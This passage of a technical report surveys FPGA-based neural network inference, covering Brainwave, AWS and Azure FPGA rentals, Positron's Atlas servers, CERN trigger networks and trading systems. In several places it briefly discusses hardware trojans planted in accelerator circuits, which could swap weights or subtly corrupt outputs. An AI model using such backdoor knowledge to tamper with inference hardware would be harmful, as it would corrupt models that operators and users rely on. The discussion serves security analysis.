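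Outside customers got access through Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's cloud service for training and running models. This access started as a preview at the company's Build conference, according to EEJournal's *Intel FPGAs Bring Power to Artificial Intelligence in Microsoft Azure*, and the slide deck dates the launch to 2018. Data Center Knowledge later reported that customers could use five image networks in production: ResNet-50, ResNet-152, VGG-16, SSD-VGG and DenseNet-121. Customers could retrain these networks on their own pictures, but Microsoft supplied the circuit, so a malicious customer could have submitted a bad model through the service but not a bad bitstream.

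Outside users included particle physicists, who ran ResNet-50 on Brainwave as a cloud service in *FPGA-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference as a Service for Particle Physics Computing*.

Microsoft also offered the networks on Data Box Edge, a device for factories, shops and hospitals that contains an Intel Arria 10. Microsoft's *FPGA acceleration at the edge* lists all five networks except SSD-VGG for the device and suggests using them to spot defects on an assembly line. Data Center Knowledge reported that the physics laboratory Fermilab, the equipment maker Olympus and a retailer it spells "Kroeger" tried an early version. Burger told the publication that about 10 FPGAs could process 10,000 images a second from 1,000 cameras. That is about 1,000 images a second per FPGA, nearly twice the rate that Fowers and colleagues had measured on an Arria 10 with ResNet-50.

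### What became of Brainwave

Microsoft does not appear to have announced when the FPGA service in Azure Machine Learning ended. Related products have closed, or are about to:

- Microsoft has issued a retirement notice for its FPGA edge device.
- Microsoft stopped supporting version 1 of the Azure Machine Learning software kit on 30 June 2026, according to Board's *Azure ML*. Customers had originally reached the FPGA models through the Azure Machine Learning kit, but Board does not mention FPGAs, and the FPGA service could have stopped earlier.
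- Azure's NP machines, on which customers load their own FPGA designs, retire on 31 May 2027, and Microsoft suggests GPU machines as replacements. They are a separate product from Brainwave.

Pages about the service are still online, but they are weak evidence that it still runs. CloudPrice's *Standard PB6s* lists a price for an Azure FPGA machine, although a third-party price list can easily outlast the product. Microsoft's Brainwave page still describes the system in the present tense, but its most recent news is from Build 2019.

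It is also unknown whether Bing still uses Brainwave. The 2020 post is the latest clear statement that it did, and Microsoft does not seem to have confirmed or denied it since. The retirement of a customer product does not show that Bing stopped using Brainwave. Microsoft may have moved Bing's models to other chips, or it may still run some of the smaller ones on FPGAs it has already paid for.

Microsoft has also not given a public reason for moving away from FPGAs, as far as its Brainwave publications show. They do describe pressures on the design, most obviously the growth of models. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, soon became far larger than the networks Brainwave was built for. According to the slide deck, Megatron, a transformer from 2019, had about 325 times as many weights as ResNet-50 and needed 2,200 times as many operations. According to the 2020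 post, GPT-3 needed 90,000 times as many operations as ResNet-50, and the computing needed for inference was growing three- to fivefold every year.

Even with the narrow format, the Stratix 10 version of Brainwave could store only about 49 million weights on the chip (306 blocks of 400 by 400), so GPT-3's 175 billion weights would have needed about 3,600 FPGAs. Brainwave could use off-chip memory instead, but it would then have lost much of its advantage on single requests.

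Burger had instead seen the same trend as an argument for FPGAs. He told Data Center Knowledge that customers would soon be asking "Can I serve this model at all?" His argument was plausible for models a few times too large for ordinary processors, which a handful of linked FPGAs could hold, but much less plausible for models that needed thousands of FPGAs.

Fowers and colleagues wrote that only one of Brainwave's techniques, tailoring the circuit to the model, required reconfigurable logic. A custom chip could use the others at a higher clock speed. In the 2020 post, Microsoft called custom silicon "a natural next step" for the most demanding parts of MSFP. It had worked with Intel on the Stratix 10 NX, which has more than 4,000 tensor blocks that handle MSFP at a peak of over 250 teraflops. Microsoft has since designed custom AI chips called Maia.

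The idea behind the number format has spread beyond FPGAs. In September 2023, the Open Compute Project's *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* standardized formats in which a small block of numbers shares one scale. Microsoft developed it with AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Nvidia and Qualcomm.

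## FPGAs in today's data centers: cloud rentals and language-model servers

Public evidence suggests that FPGAs do very little of the neural network inference in large data centers today. Amazon and Microsoft rent out FPGAs that customers could use for it, but there is little sign that many do. The startup Positron makes FPGA-based language-model servers, and its largest known installation, at Oracle, has about 340 of them. The companies that build frontier models use GPUs and custom chips.

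### Renting FPGAs in the cloud

A customer who rents an FPGA gets a virtual machine with one or more of the chips attached and, unlike Brainwave's customers, supplies the circuit. Outsiders can't tell whether a chip is running a neural network, converting video or searching a database.

Azure's NP machines each have one to four AMD Alveo U250 FPGA cards. Microsoft stopped selling one-year and three-year reservations for them on 2 April 2026 and will shut the machines down on 31 May 2027. As replacements, it suggests GPU machines with Nvidia's V100, H100 or T4. A GPU can't run an FPGA bitstream, so a customer with a working FPGA design will have to rewrite it as GPU software or move it to another FPGA cloud.

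Microsoft's documentation for the NP machines lists inference as a possible use, along with video, genomics, trading and database search. It says only that an FPGA can run specific algorithms "sometimes faster than typical CPU or GPU-based solutions". The list establishes that the machines can run neural networks, but the documentation names no users and gives no usage figures, so it doesn't show whether customers use them this way.

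AWS launched F2, its second generation of FPGA machines, in Northern Virginia and London in December 2024. By November 2025, F2 was available in eight regions, including Frankfurt, Tokyo and Seoul, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 F2 instances are now generally available* (2025). The announcement recommends F2 for genomics, multimedia processing, big data and network acceleration, among other uses.

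AWS's launch post, *Now Available*, describes some customers. The drug company AstraZeneca used thousands of first-generation F1 machines to process more than 400,000 human genomes in under two months. NeuroBlade speeds up database queries, and satellite operators process radio signals. None of these examples involves a neural network.

The lists are marketing and leave things out. A trading firm or defence contractor that runs a private neural network on F2 would have little reason to let AWS advertise it. But AWS published these posts when nearly every cloud company was advertising AI, so it would probably have included a good AI example if it had one.

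F2's FPGAs also have modest computing power by the standards of AI chips. AWS rates each one at up to 28 trillion 8-bit operations per second, less than half the 68 trillion that Taka reports for the Stratix 10 NX, an FPGA with blocks designed for neural networks.

F2 customers don't have to write their own circuits. AWS lets developers share a finished design with other accounts or publish it on AWS Marketplace, its online shop. A customer may therefore be running a circuit from a supplier it knows little about.

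Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent have rented out FPGAs too. It is unclear how much of that capacity remains or whether customers use it for neural networks.

### Positron's Atlas

The evidence of inference is much better for Positron's Atlas, a server that only runs inference. Positron started in April 2023 and delivered the first Atlas in August 2024, according to Positron AI's *About Positron*. It did this with $12.5 million of seed funding, since it could buy FPGAs and design only the circuit and the server.

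eeNews Europe's *Positron raises $23.5m for FPGA-based sustainable AI* reports that each Atlas contains eight Altera Agilex 7 FPGAs. They sit on eight cards made by BittWare. The whole server draws about 2,000 watts and needs only air cooling.

Press reports have sometimes misdescribed Atlas's hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Positron AI says its Atlas accelerator beats Nvidia H200 on inference* called the Atlas processor an ASIC, and a reader pointed out the mistake in the comments. Deutscher (2026), in *Chipmaker Positron nabs $875M to speed up inference with consumer-grade memory*, said Positron's machines do not use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor. Nordqvist (2026), in *Positron wins new backing for an AI chip built around cheaper memory*, points out that this is true only of the next generation, because Atlas has 32 gigabytes of HBM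 per accelerator.

Customers load a model by uploading its file in a standard format used on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Cameron McCaskill, Positron's head of sales, says in BittWare's *Powerful AI Inference* that the first customer was running language models 38 minutes after starting to open the box.

Compiling a new FPGA circuit takes hours, so Atlas almost certainly runs many models on one circuit, as Brainwave did. An attacker who got a trojan into that circuit could affect every model on the server. Positron AI's *Software & Systems Overview* describes the accelerator as configurable "with field updates", which suggests that Positron can replace the circuit in servers it has already sold.

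### Why memory limits the speed

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the hardware has to read nearly all of the model's weights. Brainwave kept the weights inside its FPGAs, but Atlas can't, so it fetches them from HBM for every token. The trojan that Warnecke and colleagues built also acts when the hardware fetches weights.

Altera gives this memory's peak speed as 820 gigabytes a second per FPGA, which comes to 6.56 terabytes a second for eight.

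Positron's best-known result is 280 tokens a second per user on Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. Both Tom's Hardware and IBS Electronics' *Positron AI Raises $230M for Memory-First Inference* (2026) give the number format as BF16, which takes 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per weight. The model therefore occupies 16 gigabytes, and the server has to read

280 × 16 = 4,480 gigabytes a second,

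or about 4.5 terabytes. That is 68% of the peak.

Each token took 3.6 milliseconds, of which reading the weights at peak speed would take 2.4. The remaining time was probably spent passing partial results between the eight cards, reading the stored record of the conversation, and waiting on memory delays. Even with infinitely fast arithmetic, the server could not exceed 410 tokens a second on this model if it read every 16-bit weight for every token.

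Positron AI says that Atlas uses 93% of its memory bandwidth, which would give about 380 tokens a second. Peddie, in *Positron jumps up to the big-league investment circle*, says the 93% comes from the company's internal measurements. It may apply only while the chips are reading weights, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the lower figure.

Each FPGA in an AWS F2 machine has HBM that delivers up to 460 gibibytes a second. By the same calculation, eight of them together could read the weights of Llama 3.1 8B about 247 times a second, so a customer with a good enough circuit could run a small language model on F2 at a useful speed.

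### Positron's comparisons with GPUs

Positron has published several comparisons between Atlas and Nvidia's eight-GPU DGX servers. The figures below are the company's own.

| Model | Atlas | Nvidia server |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (IBS Electronics) | 280 tokens/s per user, 2,000 W | DGX H200: 182 tokens/s per user, 5,900 W |
| Llama 2 70B, batches of eight (Positron AI) | 151.9 tokens/s per user, 1,800 W | DGX H100: 46.8 tokens/s per user, 3,800 W |
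| Mixtral 8x7B, batches of eight (Positron AI) | 319.4 tokens/s per user, 1,800 W | DGX H100: 73.4 tokens/s per user, 3,800 W |

In the Llama 3.1 comparison, Atlas produced 4.5 times as many tokens per watt. Tom's Hardware put the advantage at three times and wrote that a third party would have to verify it.

The choice of test favors Atlas because the model is too small to use much of the GPUs' memory bandwidth. Nvidia lists the H200's bandwidth as 4.8 terabytes a second, which makes 38.4 for the eight GPUs together. At 182 tokens a second, they read only 2.9 terabytes a second, less than 8% of that. Each GPU holds just 2 gigabytes of the model and can read it in under half a millisecond, but each token took 5.5 milliseconds. Most of that time must have gone to something other than reading weights, probably including communication between the GPUs.

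One H200 can hold the whole model and has enough bandwidth to generate up to 300 tokens a second. An operator would more likely put a separate copy on each GPU than split such a small model across eight. The GPU server would then handle many more users for the same power, so its performance per watt would look much better.

Atlas's memory is too slow to reach the Llama 2 figure of 151.9 tokens a second by reading 16-bit weights once for each token. At 16 bits, a model with 70 billion weights occupies 140 gigabytes, and reading it 151.9 times a second would take 21 terabytes a second, more than three times the peak of Atlas's HBM. Batching doesn't explain the difference, because the figure is for each user. With 4-bit weights the server would need only 5.3 terabytes a second, which is possible. Atlas might also have produced several tokens for each reading of the weights, for example by using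 a small model to predict tokens and the large one to check them. Positron's comparison doesn't specify the number format, so readers can't tell whether the two machines did the same work.

Batching, or serving many users at once, also changes the comparison. Atlas gives each of eight Mixtral users 319 tokens a second, or about 2,560 in total. A calculator on Positron AI's site estimates a total of 8,073 tokens a second for Mixtral at 126 per user, which implies 64 users and about three times the output. With enough users, the server runs short of arithmetic capacity before memory bandwidth, and GPUs have much more arithmetic capacity to spare. Peddie accordingly applies the claim that Atlas can beat GPUs only to work in which memory is the bottleneck.

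Jump Trading, a financial trading firm, has also tested Atlas. In a February 2026 announcement by Positron AI, Jump's technology chief, Alex Davies, said that Atlas took roughly a third as long as a comparable H100 system to return an answer on the firm's workloads. This is better evidence than Positron's own demonstrations because Jump is a customer with its own use for the machine. But the announcement also lists Jump as a lead investor in Positron, and it doesn't include details of the models.

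### How large a model fits

An Atlas server has 256 gigabytes of HBM. Positron AI says the server can run models with up to half a trillion weights. At 4 bits each, those weights would take 250 gigabytes, leaving almost no HBM for users' conversations. Atlas also has ordinary DDR5 memory, but Altera rates that at no more than 179 gigabytes a second per FPGA, about a fifth of the HBM's speed.

Speed would also be a problem if the model used all its weights for every token, because Atlas could read them at most 26 times a second. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. The server then has less to read per token, though the full model still has to fit in memory.

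DeepSeek R1, an open model from 2025, has 671 billion weights and needs at least 335 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. This exceeds both the HBM capacity of one Atlas and Positron AI's stated limit. When Positron compares its hardware with Nvidia's on R1, it shows simulated results for its future chip. Atlas is therefore better suited to small and medium-sized open models than to the largest ones.

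### Who uses Atlas

Oracle is Positron's largest known customer. In September 2026, Positron was installing more than 50 racks of Atlas servers in Oracle's cloud, according to Evertiq's *Positron raises $875M to advance next-gen inference silicon* (2026). Two months later, McCaskill said that about 340 servers were going live there that quarter (Knight, 2026, *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment*). Select's *Positron AI*, a page for investors, lists a purchase of 344 servers for $50.36 million.

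These figures are consistent with each other. They imply about seven servers and 14 kilowatts per rack, within the 7 to 15 kilowatts that Peddie reports for Atlas. They also imply a price of about $146,000 per server, a plausible bulk discount from the $175,000 that Positron once listed. But the figures probably all came from Positron, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate sources would be.

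The date the servers entered service is less clear. According to the timeline on Positron AI's site, the company had deployed the racks by August 2026, but McCaskill's remark suggests that many of the servers were still starting up in the autumn. Peddie (2026) confirms in *Positron’s Asimov puts memory first* that Atlas was running at Oracle by early November.

Oracle owns the servers, but Parasail, which sells inference as a service, uses the capacity. An app developer who sends requests to Parasail may therefore get answers from an FPGA without choosing one. Parasail was also one of the first two customers that Positron AI named in July 2025.

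The other was Cloudflare, which runs a global network for delivering websites. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported only that Cloudflare was testing Atlas, which is weaker evidence of production use. By September 2026, Evertiq was listing Jump Trading and the hosting company i3D.net as production customers and did not mention Cloudflare. Cloudflare's trial may have ended or continued without publicity.

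Another buyer is General Compute, a young company that rents out AI hardware. It has signed up for Atlas and committed to Positron's next system, but does not expect its first major installations to open until early 2027. It will offer Positron's machines alongside GPUs and chips from Cerebras and SambaNova.

Parasail and General Compute serve models for others, and Jump uses Atlas for trading. None of these customers is a leading developer of frontier models. Customers load model files themselves, so Atlas will mostly run open models, whose developers publish the weights, and the customers' own private models. The developers of the leading closed models don't release their weights, so those models could run on Atlas only if the developers put them there.

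Another startup, ElastixAI, is working on FPGA systems for language models. No known installation of its hardware is as large as Oracle's Atlas racks.

### The move to a custom chip

Positron AI plans to replace the FPGAs with a custom chip called Asimov. The company has used Atlas to test its ideas and win customers before paying for its own chip. Gavin Baker, a Positron investor, praised the company in its July 2025 announcement for having "proven that their software works before developing an ASIC".

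Asimov costs much more to develop than Atlas did. Positron's latest funding round is worth up to $875 million, seventy times the seed money that paid for Atlas. Nordqvist notes that up to $500 million of this is a second stage that may not have arrived in full. The money will pay for an engineering data center, finishing the chip and producing Titan, a server with four or eight Asimov chips.

The schedule for Positron's second generation has slipped several times. In July 2025 the company promised it for 2026. In February 2026 the company was aiming for tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory, late that year, with production in early 2027. By September it had moved production to the second half of 2027. In November, Knight reported that tape-out would happen early in 2027.

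According to Peddie, each Asimov will have between 288 gigabytes and 2.3 terabytes of LPDDR5X, a type of memory common in phones, and will read it at 2.76 terabytes a second. That is 3.4 times the peak HBM speed of one of Atlas's FPGAs. Every performance figure for Asimov is a forecast, and Positron AI bases its own on simulations. The advantage it claims over Nvidia's Blackwell servers depends heavily on the speed each user wants. Asimov would produce 2.4 times as many tokens per dollar as Blackwell at 100 tokens a second per user, and 26 times as many at 170, which is close to the fastest speed shown for Blackwell.

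Positron may keep selling FPGAs after Asimov arrives. It told Peddie that it would release each new design first on FPGAs, so that customers could try it early, and then as a custom chip. If it follows that plan, FPGAs will remain in some of its customers' data centers, but mainly for trying out designs that later become custom chips.

### The chips behind frontier models

Google trains and serves its Gemini models on its own TPUs. Anthropic uses TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs, while OpenAI has relied mostly on Nvidia GPUs. In January 2026, Microsoft, once the largest user of FPGAs for neural networks, announced the Maia 200, a custom inference chip meant partly for OpenAI's models. Microsoft gave the chip's memory bandwidth as 7 terabytes a second, so one Maia 200 can read weights faster than the eight FPGAs of an Atlas server combined. Microsoft is also buying large clusters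 of AMD GPUs (Morgan, 2026, *Microsoft Taps AMD For At Scale AI CPU And GPU Clusters*).

Oracle has both FPGAs and GPUs, which makes it useful for comparing them. The 340 Atlas servers contain 2,720 FPGAs with a combined memory bandwidth of about 2,230 terabytes a second. That equals the bandwidth of 465 Nvidia H200 GPUs, and Nvidia has since released faster ones. AMD (2025) announced that Oracle would initially install 50,000 AMD MI450 GPUs, starting in the third quarter of 2026. Oracle says its largest clusters can connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

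The difference in power is even greater. At 2,000 watts each, the Atlas servers together draw about 0.7 megawatts. Roach (2026), in *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment*, puts Oracle's deployment of Nvidia hardware at several gigawatts. If Oracle's deployment is only two gigawatts, Atlas draws about one three-thousandth as much. The comparison is rough because figures in gigawatts often include cooling and sites still under construction.

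Oracle may have bought FPGA servers partly because other accelerators are scarce. LeMagIT's *Oracle AI World 2026* (2026) describes Oracle as fitting its data centers with every accelerator on the market while rival clouds reportedly run short of computing time. Deutscher's *Oracle brings Google’s TPUs to its cloud, adds ChatGPT integrations* (2026) reports that Oracle has since added TPUs. If Oracle is buying every kind of accelerator it can get, it may stop buying FPGAs once other chips are easier to find.

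FPGAs may run more inference than these announcements show, either in private installations or on rented machines. But even if Oracle had ten times as many Atlas servers as Positron has reported, those servers would draw less than half a percent of the power of a two-gigawatt Nvidia deployment.

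## Low-latency and edge systems, from particle physics to cars

FPGAs still have an advantage over GPUs where a small network must produce an output within a few microseconds, and sometimes where a device has limited power. The best-documented example is an experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which used FPGAs to run a neural network on every crossing of the proton beams from 2024 until CERN switched off the accelerator in June 2026. Trading firms also run neural networks on FPGAs, according to a company that sells them the technology, but the firms rarely discuss it. Subaru's driver-assistance system contains a partly programmable chip, but it is unclear whether the chip runs a neural network. Most other uses are still prototypes.

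In the table below, "in service" means a system does its real job, "on trial" means it works on real data at a reduced level, and "benchmarked" means researchers have only measured a prototype.

| Use | Status in late 2026 | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting collisions at CMS | In service from 2024 to June 2026 | The operator |
| Selecting unusual collisions at ATLAS | On trial until June 2026 | A CERN physicist |
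| Financial trading | In service | A vendor that names no customers |
| Subaru's current driver assistance | Chip in service, neural network unconfirmed | The chip vendor |
| Subaru's next driver assistance | Announced | The operator |
| Satellites | In development | Researchers |
| Medicine, factories and fusion | Benchmarked | Researchers |
| Radio | Benchmarked, and marketed to wireless companies | Researchers and a vendor |
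| Defense | Marketed, no confirmed user | A vendor |

### Why CERN has only microseconds

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) crosses two proton beams 40 million times a second, or once every 25 nanoseconds. Schulte, Ramhorst and colleagues (2025), in *hls4ml*, put the resulting data at about 100 terabytes a second, or 2.5 megabytes per crossing. That is too much to store, and most crossings produce only familiar physics.

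The two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, therefore filter their data in stages. Physicists call the filter a trigger, which is unrelated to a trojan's trigger. The first stage at CMS, the Level-1 trigger, keeps 100,000 crossings a second, or one in 400. It has 3.8 microseconds to decide whether to keep each crossing, according to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025).

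The detector's electronics buffer the full data while the trigger decides which crossings to keep. The buffers hold data from about 152 crossings at any moment. After 3.8 microseconds, newer data overwrite any crossing that the trigger has not selected.

Most of that time goes to collecting signals from the detector and assembling them into particles. A network at the end of the chain has about 50 nanoseconds to run, and it has to accept data from a new crossing every 25 nanoseconds, before it has finished with the previous one. A dataflow design can do this because its layers work on different inputs at the same time.

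### How hls4ml turns a network into a circuit

Physicists at CERN and elsewhere developed hls4ml, a free tool that translates a trained network into a dataflow design. The user supplies the network, built in software such as PyTorch or Keras, and a configuration file that sets the clock speed, the number of bits for each value and how many calculations run in parallel.

The tool first converts the network into a graph of its layers and simplifies the graph, for example by merging neighboring operations (*Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)*, 2026). For each layer, hls4ml then fills in a C++ template that its developers have optimized by hand. An HLS compiler turns the C++ into a circuit description, and the chip vendor's tools produce the bitstream. For CMS's main anomaly detector, engineers used AMD's Vitis HLS and Vivado, according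 to a poster by Summers, a CERN physicist who works on the detector. They also had to write a wrapper connecting the network to the rest of the trigger's circuits.

Raising the parallelism setting makes a layer faster but uses more of the chip. A layer with 16 inputs and 64 outputs has 1,024 weights. At full parallelism it needs 1,024 multipliers and can accept a new input on every clock cycle. If each multiplier handles four weights in turn, the layer needs 256 multipliers but accepts an input only every fourth cycle. At 160 MHz, four cycles last 25 nanoseconds, which is the time between bunch crossings at the LHC, so even the smaller version could accept an input from every crossing.

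Fixed weights can reduce the hardware needed even further. To multiply x by 6, a circuit can shift the bits of x by two places to get 4x and by one place to get 2x, then add the two. Schulte and colleagues tested this method on a network that reads house numbers. It cut the network's dedicated arithmetic units from 58 to zero and its lookup tables from 69,000 to 53,000, while accuracy stayed at 93.9%.

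Using fewer bits also shrinks the circuit but lowers accuracy. Another test network sorts jets, which are sprays of particles, into five classes. Its largest version used 126,000 lookup tables and classified 81.4% of jets correctly. A version with fewer bits used 51,000 and classified 80.3% correctly. Both produced a result in 65 nanoseconds or less.

The method suits only small networks, because the weights have to fit on the chip and the HLS compiler can fail on a large design. The automatic translation is sometimes better than a handwritten circuit, but Schulte and colleagues report that it can be up to twice as bad. They counted three hls4ml networks in service at the LHC as of late 2025. One estimates the momentum of muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron, and the other two look for unusual collisions.

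### AXOL1TL and CICADA

The Level-1 trigger at CMS has 141 algorithms, each designed to detect a particular kind of collision. If a new particle left unexpected traces, they might all discard it. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) describes two neural networks that CMS added to reduce this risk. Both were trained on randomly chosen bunch crossings, without any examples of new physics.

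AXOL1TL examines particles and energy sums that the trigger has already reconstructed. It is based on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. After training on ordinary collisions, it rebuilds those well and unusual ones badly. If x is the input and x′ the rebuilt version, the anomaly score is the sum of the squared differences:

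s = Σ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Suppose an ordinary collision contains two jets with energies of 50 and 30, and the network rebuilds them as 48 and 31. The score is the sum of the squared errors, 4 + 1 = 5. In an unusual collision with energies of 50 and 200, the network might produce 49 and 90, for a score of 1 + 12,100 = 12,101. The trigger keeps any collision that scores above a set threshold.

The version that ran in 2024 left out the half of the network that rebuilds the input, to save time. Training pushes the compressed numbers for ordinary collisions toward zero, so the circuit used the sum of their squares as the score instead. Version 5, from 2025, reduces the input to a smaller set of learned features, then scores how well it can rebuild them. For most of the simulated new particles CMS tried, version 5 caught a larger share than version 4 at the same total rate, according to Giacalone (2026),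 in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*.

CICADA works earlier, before the trigger has identified any particles. Its input is an image made from the energy readings of 4,032 sections of the calorimeter, the part of the detector that measures energy. The original autoencoder was too large for the trigger, so CMS trained a much smaller network to predict the autoencoder's anomaly score directly, and only the smaller network runs on the FPGA.

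The table gives the 2024 figures from the CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026). The event counts are for the "medium" threshold.

| | AXOL1TL | CICADA |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (weights and similar values) | 2,187 | 4,112 |
| Delay | 50 ns | 81.25 ns |
| Share of a Virtex-7 FPGA's lookup tables | 4.3% | 19.6% |
| Share of its arithmetic units | None | 21% |
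| First deployed | 2024 | October 2024 |
| Collisions selected in 2024 | 4.2 billion | 12.5 million |
| Of these, selected by no other algorithm | 738 million | 2.2 million |

These networks are tiny. AXOL1TL has fewer than 2,500 weights, while a large FPGA can hold 25 million. CICADA selected far fewer collisions than AXOL1TL, mainly because it started late and processed about 1% as much data. About 17% of the collisions each network selected would otherwise have been lost.

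CMS has not reported any new physics from these collisions, and the analysis continues. As a check, physicists plotted pairs of muons from the collisions AXOL1TL selected and found clear peaks for two known particles, the J/ψ and the Z boson, although the network had not been trained to find either. CMS also acknowledges that both networks are biased toward busy, high-energy collisions, most of which the other algorithms keep anyway. The networks' scores drift when conditions in the accelerator or detector change, so physicists have to monitor the scores and retrain the networks from time to time.

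An error in either network could lose data but would be unlikely to hurt anyone. If AXOL1TL stopped flagging collisions, the 141 other algorithms would keep running, and CMS would lose only the collisions that AXOL1TL alone selects. If it flagged too many, it could crowd out other collisions, so CMS runs it at thresholds chosen to control the rate. Subtler tampering that suppressed one kind of collision might be very hard to notice, since nobody knows in advance what the missing collisions should look like.

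### What ran in 2026

AXOL1TL took data in 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to the Fast Machine Learning Foundation's *Anomaly Detection for New Physics at CMS Level 1 Trigger*. On 29 June 2026, CERN switched off the LHC for an upgrade that will last until 2030. Vami's paper, written for a conference that opened a month later, describes both networks as running, but they have had no collisions to process since the shutdown.

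In 2026, ATLAS also had an anomaly detector, GELATO. One of its networks ran on FPGAs in the first stage of the trigger, and a second ran in software on the collisions that the first had selected. When Giacalone reviewed it, GELATO was closer to a trial than to full service, because its first-stage network was selecting one collision a second against a target of 500.

FPGAs should run more networks once the upgraded collider starts. CMS is developing a jet classifier that takes up to 16 particles per jet and sorts the jets into eight categories. It has not yet processed real collisions, but in tests it improved the selection of one rare process, in which two Higgs bosons decay into four bottom quarks, by about 15%.

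Some of this work may move to custom chips. Schulte and colleagues used hls4ml to design a network with about 1,200 parameters to run on the sensor chips, where it would discard data from uninteresting tracks before it leaves the detector. In their tests, the network cut the data by 54% to 75%.

### Trading

Traders need speed because several firms may try to make the same trade when a price changes, and the first order to arrive gets it. NVIDIA's *Achieving Single-Digit Microsecond Latency Inference for Capital Markets* describes firms winning or losing orders within microseconds.

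The best public figures come from STAC, which runs and audits benchmarks for the finance industry. Its STAC-ML Markets benchmark times three LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network that Brainwave also ran. LSTM_B is about six times the size of LSTM_A, and LSTM_C is about 200 times the size of LSTM_A. The table compares an Nvidia GPU with VOLLO, the British company Myrtle.ai's product for running neural networks on FPGAs. Each figure is the time within which the system gave 99% of its answers.

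| Network | VOLLO, AMD FPGA | Nvidia GH200 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM_A | Under 2 µs | 4.61 to 4.70 µs |
| LSTM_B | Under 3 µs | 6.88 to 7.10 µs |
| LSTM_C | Under 8 µs | 15.80 µs |

The FPGA is about twice as fast throughout, but its lead is recent. An earlier VOLLO system, on Intel FPGAs, took about 5 microseconds on LSTM_A according to STAC, slightly longer than Nvidia's GPU. Both newer systems use expensive, recent hardware.

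The benchmark's timing leaves out much of the calculation. The networks read a sliding window of recent market data, which moves forward one step with each new input. The earlier steps depend only on data that have already arrived, so the system can process them in advance, and the benchmark times only the last step. A small LSTM that Nvidia published alongside its results has a window of 64 steps, of which the benchmark would time one. Nvidia says recent FPGA entries used the same approach, which makes the comparison fair. A firm would get these speeds in practice as long as market updates were far enough apart for the system to finish the advance work.

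Nvidia also measured how long a different GPU, the RTX PRO 6000, took to exchange a signal and one input with the host computer without running any network. This averaged 2.4 microseconds, out of 3.5 for the small LSTM, so a faster GPU would help little with a network that size. The exchange alone would take more than half of the 3.8 microseconds available to the whole Level-1 trigger at CMS.

The FPGA in the STAC test was on a card in an ordinary server, but an FPGA can also receive market data straight from the network. Altera lists VOLLO for network cards and stand-alone FPGAs as well as accelerator cards. It also says the kit contains everything needed to compile and run a model, with a separate version for customers who have their own FPGA tools. Most customers therefore probably load a circuit that Myrtle.ai has already compiled, just as Azure customers used a precompiled circuit with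 Brainwave.

The evidence of live use is weaker than the evidence of speed. Myrtle.ai says in a press release, *Myrtle.ai Halves Latency in Financial Machine Learning Inference Benchmark Record with VOLLO* (2026), that VOLLO has run for "hundreds of thousands of hours of production trading" at many leading firms, but it names none of them. The US stock market is open for about 1,600 hours a year, so if the company counts each FPGA separately, 200,000 hours would amount to 125 FPGAs trading for one year, or fewer in markets with longer hours. The claim is plausible, but the fleet could be quite small.

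Trading firms use FPGAs, but much of the work these chips do, such as decoding market data and checking orders, needs no neural network. The Dutch firm Optiver writes about its hardware engineers' work in live trading but doesn't say whether that hardware runs neural networks. Jump Trading, which uses Atlas servers, is one of the few firms to have discussed its own inference hardware.

AMD has also promoted neural networks to traders. In slides for a STAC conference, AMD (2023) showed a network that reads the order book, the list of current offers to buy and sell. The network answered faster but used more logic as the designer built out more of its layers in full. It was built with FINN, AMD's open-source equivalent of hls4ml. Researchers have since used FINN as a target for trojans. AMD (2024) presented FINN to the same audience again. The slides show that AMD wanted to sell to traders,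 but they aren't evidence that any firm adopted the tool.

Trading mistakes can lose money quickly. In 2012, faulty software at the US firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and lost the company more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A corrupted network would probably do less damage if separate circuits or software limited the size of its orders. Those limits would be less useful against a trojan that made slightly bad trades for months, because the losses would look much like those of a strategy that had stopped working.

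### Versal and its AI Engines

The chip in the VOLLO test belongs to AMD's Versal family. Versal chips combine programmable logic with Arm processors, which run ordinary software, and an on-chip network, whose fixed routes carry data between parts of the chip and to outside memory. Some models, including the Versal AI Edge chips that AMD sells for cars and other edge devices, also have an array of AI Engines, but the chip in the VOLLO test does not.

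An AI Engine is a processor, so it runs a program. Each instruction can start several operations at once, and each operation can work on a row of numbers. A compiler divides a network's layers among the engines, which pass their results to one another. A developer loads new software to run a different network on these fixed processors.

Data Phoenix's *AMD is expanding its portfolio with the next generation Versal Series devices* describes how AMD expects customers to divide the work. For a camera that looks for pedestrians, a typical arrangement would be:

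| Step | Part of the chip | What determines its behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Read the pixels, correct lens distortion and resize the image | Programmable logic | Bitstream |
| Carry the image and the weights to the AI Engines | On-chip network | Settings loaded at start-up |
| Run the network's layers | AI Engines | Software |
| Remove duplicate detections, track each pedestrian and request braking | Arm processors | Software |

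In this arrangement, the neural network doesn't run on FPGA logic. Someone who altered the bitstream could still corrupt the image before it reached the network, but a trojan designed to swap weights inside an FPGA accelerator circuit would have nothing to attack. Counting every Versal chip as an FPGA that runs neural networks would therefore overstate how far the trojan research applies.

Designers can also put the whole network in the programmable logic. Schulte and colleagues cite a comparison in which hls4ml circuits generally had lower delay and higher throughput than AI Engine versions of the same networks, though at worst they were twice as bad. AI Engines are more useful for networks too large to turn into dedicated circuits.

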